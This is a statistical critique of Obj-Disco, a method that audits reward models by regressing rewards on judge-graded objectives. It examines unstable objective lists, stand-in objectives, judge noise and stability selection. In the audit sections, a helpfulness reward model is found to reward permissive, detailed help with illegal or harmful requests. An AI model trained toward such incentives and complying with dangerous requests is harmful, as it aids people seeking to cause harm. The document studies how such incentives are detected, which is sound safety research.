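The wording of a true objective matters more under this constraint. Suppose the proposer names "boldness", the exact opposite of caution. The reward is then thoroughness minus boldness, and thoroughness and boldness have a correlation of 0.8. Ordinary regression still explains 100% of the variance, with weights of 1 and −1. Non-negative regression has to set the weight on boldness to zero, so the pair explains only the 10% that thoroughness explains alone. It is therefore worth testing a candidate's grades with the sign reversed before rejecting it.

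Requiring non-negative weights can also make an early mistake permanent. Efron and colleagues note that weights can never decrease in a non-negative version of forward stagewise regression. In the example, organisation would keep its weight of 0.14, and thoroughness and caution would stop at 0.89 each. The resulting list explains 96% of the variance but includes organisation, which the reward does not use. The non-negative lasso can reduce organisation's weight, and with zero penalty it reaches the correct solution here because both true weights are positive.

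## An audit that named different objectives on each run

The mistakes so far came from correlations among the candidates, so repeating the search on new responses would usually produce them again. Obj-Disco's lists can also change between runs on the same reward model. Chen and colleagues ran it 34 times on an openly available reward model for helpfulness, looking for incentives that a developer wouldn't want. More than half of the runs found one, but the lists the researchers published differ on what it is.

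### The set-up and the detection rates

The reward model is a version of GPT-2 Large that scores helpfulness. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example dialogues, then trained it on this reward with GRPO. They took the prompts from the harmlessness portion of a public dialogue dataset, where many users ask for help with something dangerous or illegal. Helpfulness conflicts with safety on such prompts. For example, a more specific answer about how to break into a house is both more helpful and more harmful.

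After each run, GPT-4.1 mini, which had also proposed the candidates, classified the discovered objectives as aligned or misaligned. It read their names but not the responses. Its instructions were to flag only objectives that clearly promote harm, such as prejudice, privacy violations or agreement with users regardless of the truth.

| Method | Trials with a misaligned objective, out of 34 | Share | p-value against Obj-Disco |
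|---|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 20 | 58.8% | |
| Fixed list of 15 objectives | 15 | 44.1% | 0.33 |
| Obj-Disco with random prompts | 11 | 32.4% | 0.051 |
| Fixed list of 3 objectives | 8 | 23.5% | 0.006 |
| Iter-Filter | 7 | 20.6% | 0.003 |
| Zero-Shot with 3 prompts | 2 | 5.9% | <0.001 |
| Zero-Shot | 0 | 0.0% | <0.001 |

The comparison with Iter-Filter is the best evidence that the regression helps. Iter-Filter, which picks among its candidates at random, ended up with a misaligned objective about a third as often. The row for random prompts isolates the effect of choosing which prompts the proposer reads. Showing it the prompts with the largest residuals raised the rate from 32.4% to 58.8%, though that gain is somewhat uncertain (p = 0.051).

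The result for the fixed list of 15 is less favourable to open-ended discovery. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in the fixed list's favour to 38 in Obj-Disco's. Chen and colleagues discount this baseline because it relies on a "manually-curated" set, but their appendix describes a nearly automatic process. A language model proposed objectives from small batches of prompts, and the usual two checks removed some, until 20 remained. Each trial then drew 15 of the 20 at random. Some of the 20 were misaligned, such as "amplify speculation and guessing in uncertain contexts", so the regression could select harmful objectives. A fixed list also uses the same wording every time, which makes its runs easier to compare.

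A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would have had a 41% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the runs are independent, running it three times would raise the chance that at least one run flags a problem to 93%. The extra runs would also increase any false alarms. The 34 trials can't show how common false alarms are, because all of them were run on the same reward model.

### Four lists from one reward model

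Chen and colleagues print four of the Obj-Disco trials as representative.

| Trial | Discovered objectives and weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | Specificity and clarity in practical advice (.35); more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (.08); length and verbosity (.27) |
| 2 | Informativeness and detail (.71); explicit personal or sensitive details (.11) |
| 3 | Informativeness and depth of detail (.33); less explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities (.03); biased and prejudiced language (.10) |
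| 4 | Specificity and detail (.78); repetition and verbosity in refusals or disclaimers (.03); ethical and safety-related filtering (.00) |

The first entry hardly changes between trials. It is always detail, informativeness or specificity, and it always has the largest weight. The smaller entries have little in common. The paper counts three of the four trials as revealing misaligned behaviour, but the fault concerns permissiveness in trial 1, private information in trial 2 and prejudice in trial 3. A trial counts as a success towards the 58.8% detection rate whichever fault it identifies, so the rate doesn't measure how often two trials agree.

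Trials 1 and 3 seem to contradict each other. The weights can't be negative, so trial 1 implies that the reward rises when a response discusses illegal acts more permissively, while trial 3 implies that it rises when a response endorses them less. A developer who saw only trial 1 would worry about the reward model's effect on safety, but would find the corresponding entry in trial 3 reassuring.

### Possible causes of the disagreement

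The two statements could both be true. A response can explain how burglars choose a house while making clear that burglary is wrong. A helpfulness reward model might reward both the explanation and the disapproval, in which case each trial found one part of a real mixture. The incentives might also differ between prompts, with permissiveness rewarded on questions about drugs and disapproval on questions about violence.

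The proposer may also have proposed different objectives in each trial. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its randomness can produce different objectives on different runs and makes exact replication difficult. The regression in trial 3 couldn't select "more permissiveness" if it wasn't among the proposed objectives.

Different proposals can reverse the sign of a later objective. Let $D$ be detail and $P$ permissiveness, with a correlation of 0.5, and let the reward be $R = D - 0.1P$. If detail is already on the list, permissiveness gets a weight of −0.1, so Obj-Disco could add "less permissive" with a weight of 0.1. If the first round had instead selected a rougher description of detail, one that has a correlation of 0.8 with $D$ and is otherwise unrelated to $P$, permissiveness would get a weight of +0.11, because it makes up for some of the detail that the rougher description misses.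 The same reward and responses would therefore produce "less permissive" on one list and "more permissive" on the other.

Sampling noise alone may explain entries this small. Chen and colleagues fitted the final weights to 100 randomly sampled prompts and report no standard errors. Suppose the reward and the grades both run from 0 to 1, the grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 independent responses, the standard error of a weight is $0.1/(0.2\times\sqrt{100}) = 0.05$. A weight of .08 would then be 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a weight of .03 only 0.6. Using responses from several checkpoints would reduce the error somewhat, but non-negative regression would still give an objective with no effect, or its opposite, a small positive weight about half the time.

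Finally, several entries may be near-duplicates with different wording, in which case the runs agree more than they appear to. On prompts that ask for something harmful, "more permissiveness", "explicit sensitive details" and "detail" may all describe responses that do what the user asked.

The published lists support an incentive for detail, which also appears in the four lists printed for random prompts and the four for two checkpoints, and has the largest weight in nine of the twelve lists. They can't show which explanation is right for the smaller entries, because they omit the rejected candidates and the judge's grades. It would help to have the judge grade one set of responses on every objective from the four trials. A correlation near −1 between "more permissiveness" and "less endorsement" would mean that the trials conflict, while a correlation near zero would mean that the two objectives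 describe different qualities and could both go into one regression.

### Using only the first and last checkpoints

In another version of the audit, the proposer received responses from only the base model and the final checkpoint. Chen and colleagues report that this version captured critical misaligned behaviour in one of four trials, compared with three of four for the full method. Its lists also tended to contain overlapping objectives. One included both "willingness to generate detailed responses" (.90) and "verbosity and repetitive elaboration" (.05).

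Four trials per version are too few to show that the intermediate checkpoints matter. If both versions had an underlying rate of 50%, there would still be a 29% chance of their counts differing by at least this much. The count also depends on which descriptions are treated as equivalent to "permissiveness". Two of the other lists include "explicitness in addressing sensitive topics" (.19) and "literal compliance with user prompts" (.18), which could describe much the same behaviour when the user has asked for help with a crime.

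Weights are harder to interpret when objectives on the same list are similar. A correlation of 0.98 between two objectives multiplies the sampling variance of each one's weight by 25, so the split of .90 and .05 might change considerably on new responses even if the total stayed the same.

### How often the wrong paraphrase wins

Near-duplicates can also change which name appears at all. Suppose the reward is $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, where $x_1$ is the true objective and $\varepsilon$ is unrelated noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A paraphrase $x_2$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $x_1$, and both are standardised. Greedy selection compares their inner products with the reward, which differ by

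$$\langle x_1-x_2,\,y\rangle = (1-\rho)+\langle x_1-x_2,\,\varepsilon\rangle .$$

The first term favours the true objective. The second is random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}$ for $n$ responses. Dividing one by the other gives the probability that the paraphrase wins:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n(1-\rho)}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho=0.98$, $n=100$ and as much noise as signal ($\sigma=1$), the expression in brackets is −1, and the wrong phrasing wins about 16% of the time.

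| Correlation between phrasings | Wrong one wins, 100 responses | Wrong one wins, 400 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.3% | <0.1% |
| 0.95 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.98 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 24% | 7.9% |

More paraphrases make the problem worse. With four, each correlated at 0.98 with the true objective but differing from it in unrelated ways, the greedy fit picks the true objective only about half the time. The variance explained doesn't reveal the mistake, since picking a paraphrase lowers it only from 50% to 48%.

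In this example the right name exists, and enough responses will reveal it. A learned reward may have no exact name, so the differences between phrasings may mean even less. Chen and colleagues also had 15 people grade responses on discovered objectives, and those grades had a correlation of 0.50 with the judge's. When the judge gives responses almost the same grades under two phrasings, the choice between the phrasings depends on differences much smaller than the gap between the judge and a human reader.

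### Stability selection and the split vote

A natural response to unstable lists is to repeat the search and keep what recurs. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) turned this into a procedure. The analyst runs the selection method about 100 times, each time on a new random half of the data. Each candidate's score is the share of runs that selected it, and only candidates that score above a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9, stay on the list.

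The procedure comes with a limit on false selections. If each run selects $q$ of $p$ candidates on average and the threshold is $\pi$, the expected number of irrelevant candidates on the final list is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

For three selections from 54 candidates and a threshold of 0.9, the limit on the expected number of false selections is 0.21. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) shows that this limit holds even with a single split of the data, if the analyst uses both halves. However, the limit relies on the assumptions that the method does at least as well as random guessing and that all irrelevant candidates are statistically interchangeable. A stand-in that resembles a true objective violates the second assumption.

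A stand-in can also be stable across subsamples. The candidate "informative and well explained" had an inner product of 1.2 with the reward, while each of the two true objectives had 1, so with enough responses it would be selected first in every subsample. To break such patterns, Meinshausen and Bühlmann randomize the selection itself. Each step of their version of orthogonal matching pursuit picks at random among the candidates whose inner product is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest.

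With $\alpha=0.8$, all three candidates qualify for the first step. Two-thirds of the time, a true objective is picked first, and the other true one follows because the blend's inner product has dropped to 0.6 and no longer qualifies. One-third of the time, the blend is picked first and one of the true objectives joins it. Over many two-step runs, each true objective scores 83% and the blend 33%, so a threshold of 60% returns the right pair. With $\alpha=0.9$, the value in Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulations, only the blend qualifies at the first step, so it appears on every list. They report a proof that the randomised version can find the true list from enough data even when the exact recovery condition fails, provided $\alpha$ is low enough.

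Paraphrases can cause the opposite error by keeping a real objective off the list. If five descriptions of detail are equally good, each run needs only one and selects it by chance, so each description scores about 20% and none passes the threshold. Detail is then missing from the results even though every run selected it. Counting by exact wording would cause this problem in the audit's four printed trials, because their first entries are all worded differently and each wording appears in 25% of the trials.

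Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this result for the lasso. In their model, the outcome depends on a hidden quality and, slightly less, on a variable the analyst can observe. The analyst also has two nearly perfect measures of the hidden quality. As the sample grows, the lasso selects one of these measures first, each with probability approaching one half, and the observable variable second. Stability selection therefore scores the observable variable near 100% and each measure of the hidden quality near 50%, even though the hidden quality has the larger effect. In simulations with ten measures of the hidden quality, ten weaker true predictors and 80 irrelevant variables, many of the weaker predictors scored higher than any of the ten measures, and for most model sizes the resulting models predicted worse than the plain lasso.

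### Selecting groups of paraphrases

Faletto and Bien address this by sorting the candidates into clusters and scoring each cluster by the share of runs that selected at least one of its members. The five descriptions of detail, grouped as one cluster, would score near 100%. The limit on false selections still holds, but it now applies to clusters. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already suggested counting sets of related variables in this way.

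The regression can then use the average of the scores in a selected cluster, which may measure the underlying quality better than any single score. If each of five descriptions has a correlation of 0.90 with that quality and their errors are independent, the average has a correlation of 0.98. The gain will be smaller when one LLM judge grades all five, because it is likely to make similar mistakes on each.

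*Correlated variables in regression* (Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues, 2012) also selects whole clusters, accepting more false positives to avoid missing a true variable. It clusters by canonical correlation, the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one group and any weighted sum of another, which can detect overlap that pairwise correlations understate. If a blend has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two unrelated objectives and is first grouped with one of them, that pair's canonical correlation with the other objective is 0.98, so all three end up in one cluster. The cluster contains both of the reward's objectives, but a reader can't tell from it that the reward has two separate ones.

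Clusters can also be wrong, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that a bad assignment gives misleading stability scores. It proposes comparing the subspaces that selected variables span. Two lists can then count as similar without sharing a single objective, as long as weighted sums of each list's scores can closely approximate the other's. I would still want an audit to name the objectives, and *Sparse regression and marginal testing using cluster prototypes* (2015) has a useful way to present them. It fits the model with one prototype from each cluster and reports the prototype's potential "doppelgängers". An audit could likewise list each discovered objective with the alternatives that fit about as well.

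The elastic net handles duplicates through the weights. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, note that the lasso tends to pick one variable from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected". They add a penalty on the squared weights:

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_j|w_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j w_j^2 .$$

Suppose five identical objectives share a total weight of 1. The lasso's penalty is the same however the weight is divided. The elastic net also penalizes the sum of squared weights, with strength $\lambda_2$. That sum is 1 if one objective has all the weight and 0.2 if each has a fifth, so the elastic net divides the weight equally. For two objectives with correlation $\rho$, Zou and Hastie proved that the weights differ by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$ when both have the same sign.

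An elastic-net list would therefore include all five descriptions of detail, at 0.2 each, and the reader would have to add them up. This is better than choosing arbitrarily among true synonyms, but worse when one of two correlated objectives is true and the other is a stand-in, because the stand-in also gets some of the weight. Bühlmann and colleagues add that the elastic net ignores the correlation structure and still has difficulty when groups of variables are nearly linearly dependent.

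Each Obj-Disco run generates its own candidates, so applying any of these methods requires a common pool. Four runs of three rounds would produce at most 216 candidates. Once the judge has graded them all on the same responses, repeating the selection on subsamples requires only new regressions, not new grades. If the selected clusters stay the same across subsamples but change between full runs, the variation comes from the proposer. If they change even with the pool fixed, either the sample is too small or the candidates explain the reward about equally well.

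### When the choice of synonym matters

The difference doesn't matter to a developer if Obj-Disco prints "informativeness and detail" on one run and "informativeness and depth of detail" on the next, because both names lead to the same expectations about the model and the same decision about what to change.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee this. Two descriptions can have a correlation of 0.98 if they receive the same scores on 98% of responses and unrelated scores on the other 2%. If that 2% consists of responses to requests for help with crimes, the developer needs to know which description is right, and an average over all prompts won't show that. Scoring responses to many harmful requests on both descriptions would be more informative than adding ordinary prompts. Training can also weaken the correlation. For example, "detail" and "length" scores would diverge if the model learned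 to pad its answers.

Whether the audit labels a trial misaligned depends partly on how the objectives are worded. One list from the random-prompt version includes "increase factual specificity about poisons" (.23), yet Chen and colleagues say that none of the four trials printed for that version found any misalignment. The classifier's instructions help explain this, since they describe greater specificity as generally helpful and tell it to treat ambiguous objectives as aligned. But in another trial, Chen and colleagues treat "increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions" as misaligned. If the regression selected between two such phrasings almost by chance, then whether the trial counted towards the 58.8% would also depend partly on chance.

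### The patching experiment

That objective about illegal activity had a weight of .52. The others on the list were relevance and factual informativeness (.24) and explicitness and directness (.06). To try to fix the reward, Chen and colleagues replaced the illegal-activity objective with "reduce facilitation of illegal or harmful advice", retrained the model on the revised objectives with GRPO, and ran Obj-Disco ten more times. None of the ten lists contained a misaligned objective.

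The change is very unlikely to be luck. If each run still had a 58.8% chance of raising an alarm, ten clean runs in a row would happen about once in 7,000 attempts. But ten clean runs don't rule out a smaller problem, because they are also consistent with an alarm rate as high as 26%.

The same tool made the diagnosis and checked the fix, so a harmful incentive that its proposer tends to miss, or that its classifier tends to label harmless, could go undetected both times. The researchers had also written the new reward and left the harmful objective out of it, so a search of its incentives should find nothing misaligned whether or not the original diagnosis was correct. The ten clean runs are more useful as a test for false alarms, which the 34 trials lacked, than as confirmation of the diagnosis.

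The weight of .52 is another reason to doubt the diagnosis. It is more than six times the weight on permissiveness in trial 1, and this list has no separate entry for detail, which had the largest weight in all four of the trials above. The weight on "Detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions" may reflect a preference for detail in general. A corrective objective about illegal advice would make the model safer even then, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original reward favoured detail about illegal activity or detail in general.

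The only list printed from after the patch also only partly matches the objectives behind it. It contains explanatory detail (.18), factual correctness and avoidance of private information (.39), and less offensive or harmful language (.31). The last is the closest to the corrective objective, but a response can use polite language and still explain how to pick a lock. Counting how often the original and patched models comply with a separate set of harmful requests would test whether the patch worked, without relying on Obj-Disco. Rewriting responses to change only the amount of illegal detail would test whether the diagnosis was right.

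## Objective scores that rise and fall together

Two descriptions of detail get similar scores because they mean nearly the same thing. Scores for correctness and style often rise and fall together too, even though the two qualities are quite different. Many published correlations between response qualities are well above the coherence bound's limits of 0.33 for two true objectives and 0.20 for three.

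The scores are correlated for three reasons. First, good qualities really do occur together in responses, and only different responses can separate them. Second, judges let an overall impression affect every grade, though better judging reduces this effect. Third, pooling responses from different stages of training links any two qualities that both improve, and a different regression removes this link.

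### Measured correlations

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents more than 21,000 responses that people rated on five attributes. Helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness and 0.50 with coherence, meaning clear and consistent writing. Its correlations with complexity and verbosity were much lower.

LLM judges can be even worse at separating criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They told the judges not to mix the criteria, but most pairs of criteria still had average rank correlations above 0.93. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60 across 210 attempts, which suggests that they measure two or three underlying qualities.

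| Source | Qualities compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Feuer and colleagues | Five criteria for chat responses | Above 0.93 for most pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness and correctness | 0.94 |
| *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* | Five criteria for consulting work | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness and coherence | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness and complexity | 0.18 |
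| Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness and verbosity | 0.06 |

Only the last two rows are below 0.20. A candidate set fails the bound if any pair exceeds the limit, so any set with both helpfulness and correctness fails.

The link is weaker among responses to a single prompt. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used pass-or-fail verdicts on criteria written for each prompt. They estimated a response's overall quality from all the verdicts but one, and used the estimate to predict the remaining verdict. Responses that passed the remaining criterion had higher estimates than those that failed it 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the responses pass and the estimates are normally distributed, the correlation between estimate and verdict is only about 0.28.

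### A candidate that means "good response"

High correlations don't always mislead greedy selection. Suppose every objective's score mixes a common part $g$, the general quality of the response, with a part of its own:

$$x_j = \sqrt{h}\,g + \sqrt{1-h}\,u_j .$$

If the parts $u_j$ are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, every pair of objectives has correlation $h$. For $k$ true objectives and an outside candidate of the same kind, the sum in Tropp's exact recovery condition is

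$$\frac{kh}{1+(k-1)h},$$

which is below 1 whenever $h$ is. Without noise, greedy selection therefore finds the true list even at the correlations that Feuer and colleagues measured. With three true objectives the sum is 0.82 at $h=0.60$ and 0.98 at $h=0.93$, so very little noise is enough to cause a mistake at the higher value.

A candidate that measures $g$ itself is more dangerous. If the reward is an equal sum of $k$ true objectives, this candidate's inner product with the reward is $k\sqrt{h}$, while each true objective's is $1+(k-1)h$. Greedy fitting never picks the candidate first when there are two true objectives, but it does with three whenever $h$ exceeds 0.25, and with five whenever $h$ exceeds about 0.06.

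At $h=0.60$ with three true objectives, "good response" explains 82% of the reward's variance and each true objective alone explains 73%, so greedy fitting picks "good response" first. From this pick, the user learns only that the reward model prefers good responses. As with the blend of informativeness and clarity, refitting reduces the weight of "good response" to zero once all the true objectives are on the list, but a user who stops at three objectives gets "good response" and two of the true ones.

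### Qualities that really occur together

Some correlations remain when no judge is involved. *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) measured the length of Reddit summaries in characters and their reading difficulty with a standard formula. The two had a correlation of 0.35, just above the limit for two objectives.

Correlations also depend on which responses the analyst collects. In the HelpSteer data (2023), helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence and 0.26 with verbosity. In HelpSteer2, whose responses came from stronger models, the figures were 0.94, 0.50 and 0.06. Wang and colleagues explain that almost all the newer responses were coherent, so factual accuracy mattered more to how helpful they seemed. A candidate set can therefore become easier or harder for greedy selection when a better language model writes the responses, even if the reward model stays the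 same.

Differences between prompts have a similar effect. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that 64% of the variance in HelpSteer2's complexity ratings is between prompts, compared with 2% for helpfulness. For rewards from the model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, it is 57%. Preference training leaves each prompt's average reward arbitrary, so greedy fitting could add complexity to the list of objectives because it correlates with these averages, even if it doesn't affect which response wins. An analyst with several responses per prompt can prevent this by subtracting each prompt's average from the rewards and the objective scores.

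### One impression, several grades

A judge who likes a response overall may give it higher grades on everything. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the term to Thorndike's work in 1920. The effect is hard to measure because a good response may deserve high grades on everything.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. Twelve LLM judges graded 977 Portuguese practice essays on the five skills tested in Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The average correlation between a judge's scores for different skills ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Human scores for the same essays had an average correlation of 0.64, and Sunkavalli attributes most of the correlation in the judges' scores to students who write well in several respects.

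Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to control for each essay's overall level, each judge's severity and each skill's difficulty. The remaining parts of the grades had an average correlation of 0.26, which on its own would exceed the limit for three objectives. But this estimate depends heavily on the calibration, since the same human raters showed correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 in one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 in another. In a comparison that used the same essays and calibration for people and models, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

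Grading each skill in a separate call reduced the median correlation between skill scores from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate calls as its main method, citing halo effects. Obj-Disco already scores objectives separately, since its scoring template contains one objective at a time.

Feuer and colleagues collected all their scores in a single pass. When they scored the criteria separately, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models did not, and they conclude that the single pass did not cause the failures. This check doesn't rule out that a single pass makes objective scores more correlated, because models can keep the same ranking while the correlation between criteria falls across individual responses.

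The human ratings in HelpSteer2 also seem to share errors. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects the quality itself and not error. If two scores have independent errors, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Poolwise* gives a single rater's reliability as 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness. Averaging three raters would raise both to about 0.83, so with independent errors the correlation between helpfulness and correctness should be at most about 0.83, but it is 0.94.

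Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, which complicates the comparison. Agreement is higher in their final data, at 0.79, but using that figure as the reliability raises the ceiling only to 0.92. The same people rated both attributes, so someone who missed a factual mistake probably rated the response too highly on both.

### Pooling responses from different checkpoints

Obj-Disco fits its weights to responses from several checkpoints at once. This can create a correlation between qualities that have none at any single checkpoint. Take two qualities that are unrelated within each of five checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 1, and let both averages rise evenly from 0 to 3. The five averages are 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, and their variance is 1.125. In the pooled data each quality has variance $1+1.125$, while the covariance comes entirely from the averages, so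 the correlation is

$$\frac{1.125}{1+1.125}\approx 0.53 .$$

This is an original calculation, not a measurement from a training run. It also shows that a small improvement is enough to reach the limits. A rise of two standard deviations creates a correlation of 0.33, and a rise of 1.4 standard deviations creates a correlation of 0.20.

Training can also make two good qualities look opposed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on checklists of criteria, and the responses became more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Pooling responses from before and after such training would lower the correlation between completeness and correctness, even if the more complete responses at each checkpoint were also more correct.

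Testing candidates on the last checkpoint, as Obj-Disco does, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the reward equals one of the two rising qualities, but the only candidate is the other. A regression with a constant term, fitted to the first four checkpoints, gives this irrelevant candidate a weight of 0.41. Including it reduces the mean squared error at the fifth checkpoint from 4.52 to 2.38 because it predicts part of the rise in the average reward. Yet the candidate is uncorrelated with the reward among the responses at that checkpoint.

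The true quality would win easily if it were also a candidate. But when there are several true objectives, a candidate that only tracks training can explain more of the variance than any of them. A formatting habit could do this if it became steadily more common and varied little between responses at the same checkpoint. It would correspond to $g$, the component shared by every quality that improves. If the reward is an equal sum of three qualities that rise as in the example, the habit explains 77% of the pooled variance, while each true objective explains 69%. Obj-Disco's trend check would not remove such a candidate, because its average follows a smooth curve.

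### Centring within checkpoints

The remedy is to subtract each checkpoint's average from the rewards and objective scores before fitting. In the two-quality example, this reduces the correlation from 0.53 to zero. Giving the regression a separate constant for each checkpoint has the same effect. The reward model doesn't change during this training, so comparing responses from the same checkpoint is enough to learn how it scores different qualities.

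The drawback of centring is that it removes 53% of each quality's variance in the example. It removes all the variance of a quality that changes between checkpoints but not within them. If no response contains a disclaimer before a certain checkpoint and every response contains one afterwards, the centred disclaimer scores are all zero. The regression then can't select disclaimers, even if the reward model gives much higher rewards to responses that contain them.

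The judge's errors also make up a larger share of the variance in scores after centring. If the errors have a variance of 0.25, the reliability of a score falls from 0.89 in the pooled data to 0.80 within checkpoints.

A reasonable compromise is to choose objectives and weights from the centred data, then check whether they predict the rise in average reward. If they predict much less than the actual rise, the list of objectives may be missing a quality that changed between checkpoints. Five averages are too few to identify the missing quality by regression, because almost any two steadily rising series are highly correlated.

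### A true objective with noisy grades

If a judge grades the true objective less reliably than a stand-in, greedy selection may choose the stand-in no matter how many responses the analyst collects. The recovery theorems don't cover this case.

Suppose the reward is exactly thoroughness, and the other candidate objective is the number of points a response covers. The two qualities have a correlation of 0.98, but the number of points is easier to grade. If the grading errors are independent, a score's correlation with the reward equals the correlation between the quality it measures and the reward, multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability.

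| Candidate | Correlation of the quality with the reward | Reliability of its scores | Correlation of the scores with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Number of points | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Greedy fitting picks the stand-in over thoroughness, and fitting on more responses makes that choice more certain. With these reliabilities, it would do so at any correlation between the two above 0.86.

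Adding more objectives doesn't correct this mistake. If thoroughness is added second, refitting gives it a weight of 0.20 and leaves 0.79 on the number of points. An exhaustive search for the best single objective would also select the number of points, because it predicts the reward better than thoroughness does.

The reliabilities in the example are realistic. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports values from 0.70 to 0.87 for LLM judges rating the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of dialogue. Human ratings can be less reliable. *Poolwise* gives 0.44 for verbosity and 0.31 for complexity. A computer can count characters without error, so a character count would beat a quality graded with a reliability of 0.62 if the count's correlation with that quality exceeded 0.79.

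Averaging repeated grades helps if their errors are independent. In that case, thoroughness would need five grades per response for the fit to choose it over a stand-in graded once. But different judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 in one test of nine models, which made the panel equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, so the fit would still choose the stand-in.

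A judge's errors can also grow during training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which is also Obj-Disco's usual judge. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied at each checkpoint, the share that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. Training on some other reward is less likely to teach a model to exploit this judge's mistakes, but measuring Model-Fit involves training a model on the judge's scores.

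An analyst who knows the reliabilities can divide each correlation with the reward by the square root of the candidate's reliability. This gives 1.00 for thoroughness and 0.98 for the number of points, which restores the right order. Repeating the same call isn't enough to estimate reliability, because a judge can make the same mistake every time. Nine of Sunkavalli's twelve judges gave reproducible scores from a single call, but their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

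### How well Obj-Disco's judge agrees with people

In Obj-Disco's user study, human and model scores had a correlation of 0.497, based on 400 grades. Participants saw an objective's description, a rubric and sample answers, much as the judge did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge room for improvement but conclude that their check partly captures whether people can interpret an objective.

The figure reflects errors by the participants as well as the judge. The judge's scores would correlate with error-free human grades at about 0.63 if one participant's grades were as reliable as a single HelpSteer2 rating of helpfulness, and at 0.89 if they were only as reliable as a rating of complexity. The participants' agreement with one another would show which estimate is closer.

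The pooled correlation also combines different objectives, so it can rise when people and the judge both give high grades for clarity and low grades for humour, even if they disagree about which responses are clearer or funnier. The reliability of each objective's grades matters more than the average when choosing between a true objective and a stand-in. To estimate the errors for each objective separately, the analyst would need several people to grade the same responses on both.

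## Testing an objective by rewriting the response

Better judging and centred data improve the scores that go into a regression, but the regression still depends on the responses that a language model happened to write. To separate two qualities, an analyst can instead rewrite an existing response to add or remove one of them, keep the rest the same, and score the new version.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, treat this as causal inference. Let $Y(1)$ be a version of a response to prompt $X$ that has the quality, and $Y(0)$ a version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. The effect of the quality on the reward $R$ is the average difference

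$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

If we instead simply compare the average reward of responses with and without the quality, the difference also includes the effects of anything correlated with the quality, such as extra typos in negative film reviews.

When the reward is a weighted sum of objectives, raising one objective by a standard deviation while holding the others fixed changes the score by exactly that objective's weight, with no credit borrowed from correlated objectives. In the thoroughness-and-caution example, raising either objective this way would change the score by its full weight of 1. Reorganising a response without making it more thorough or cautious would not change the score. The test also doesn't need a judge's grades, so it doesn't favour a stand-in that is easy to grade over a true objective that is hard to grade.

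### What an edit shows about a blend

The reward is the sum of the two true objectives. At $\rho=0.6$, the blend of informativeness and clarity equals 0.6 times each true objective plus 0.53 times enthusiasm. This makes the blend harder to test, because a rewriter can raise it by one standard deviation in several ways.

| Quality raised by one standard deviation | What the rewriter changes | Change in reward |
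|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Informativeness by 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Clarity | Clarity by 1.00 | +1.00 |
| Enthusiasm | Enthusiasm by 1.00 | 0 |
| The blend | Informativeness and clarity by 0.83 each | +1.67 |
| The blend | Informativeness by 1.67 | +1.67 |
| The blend | Enthusiasm by 1.89 | 0 |

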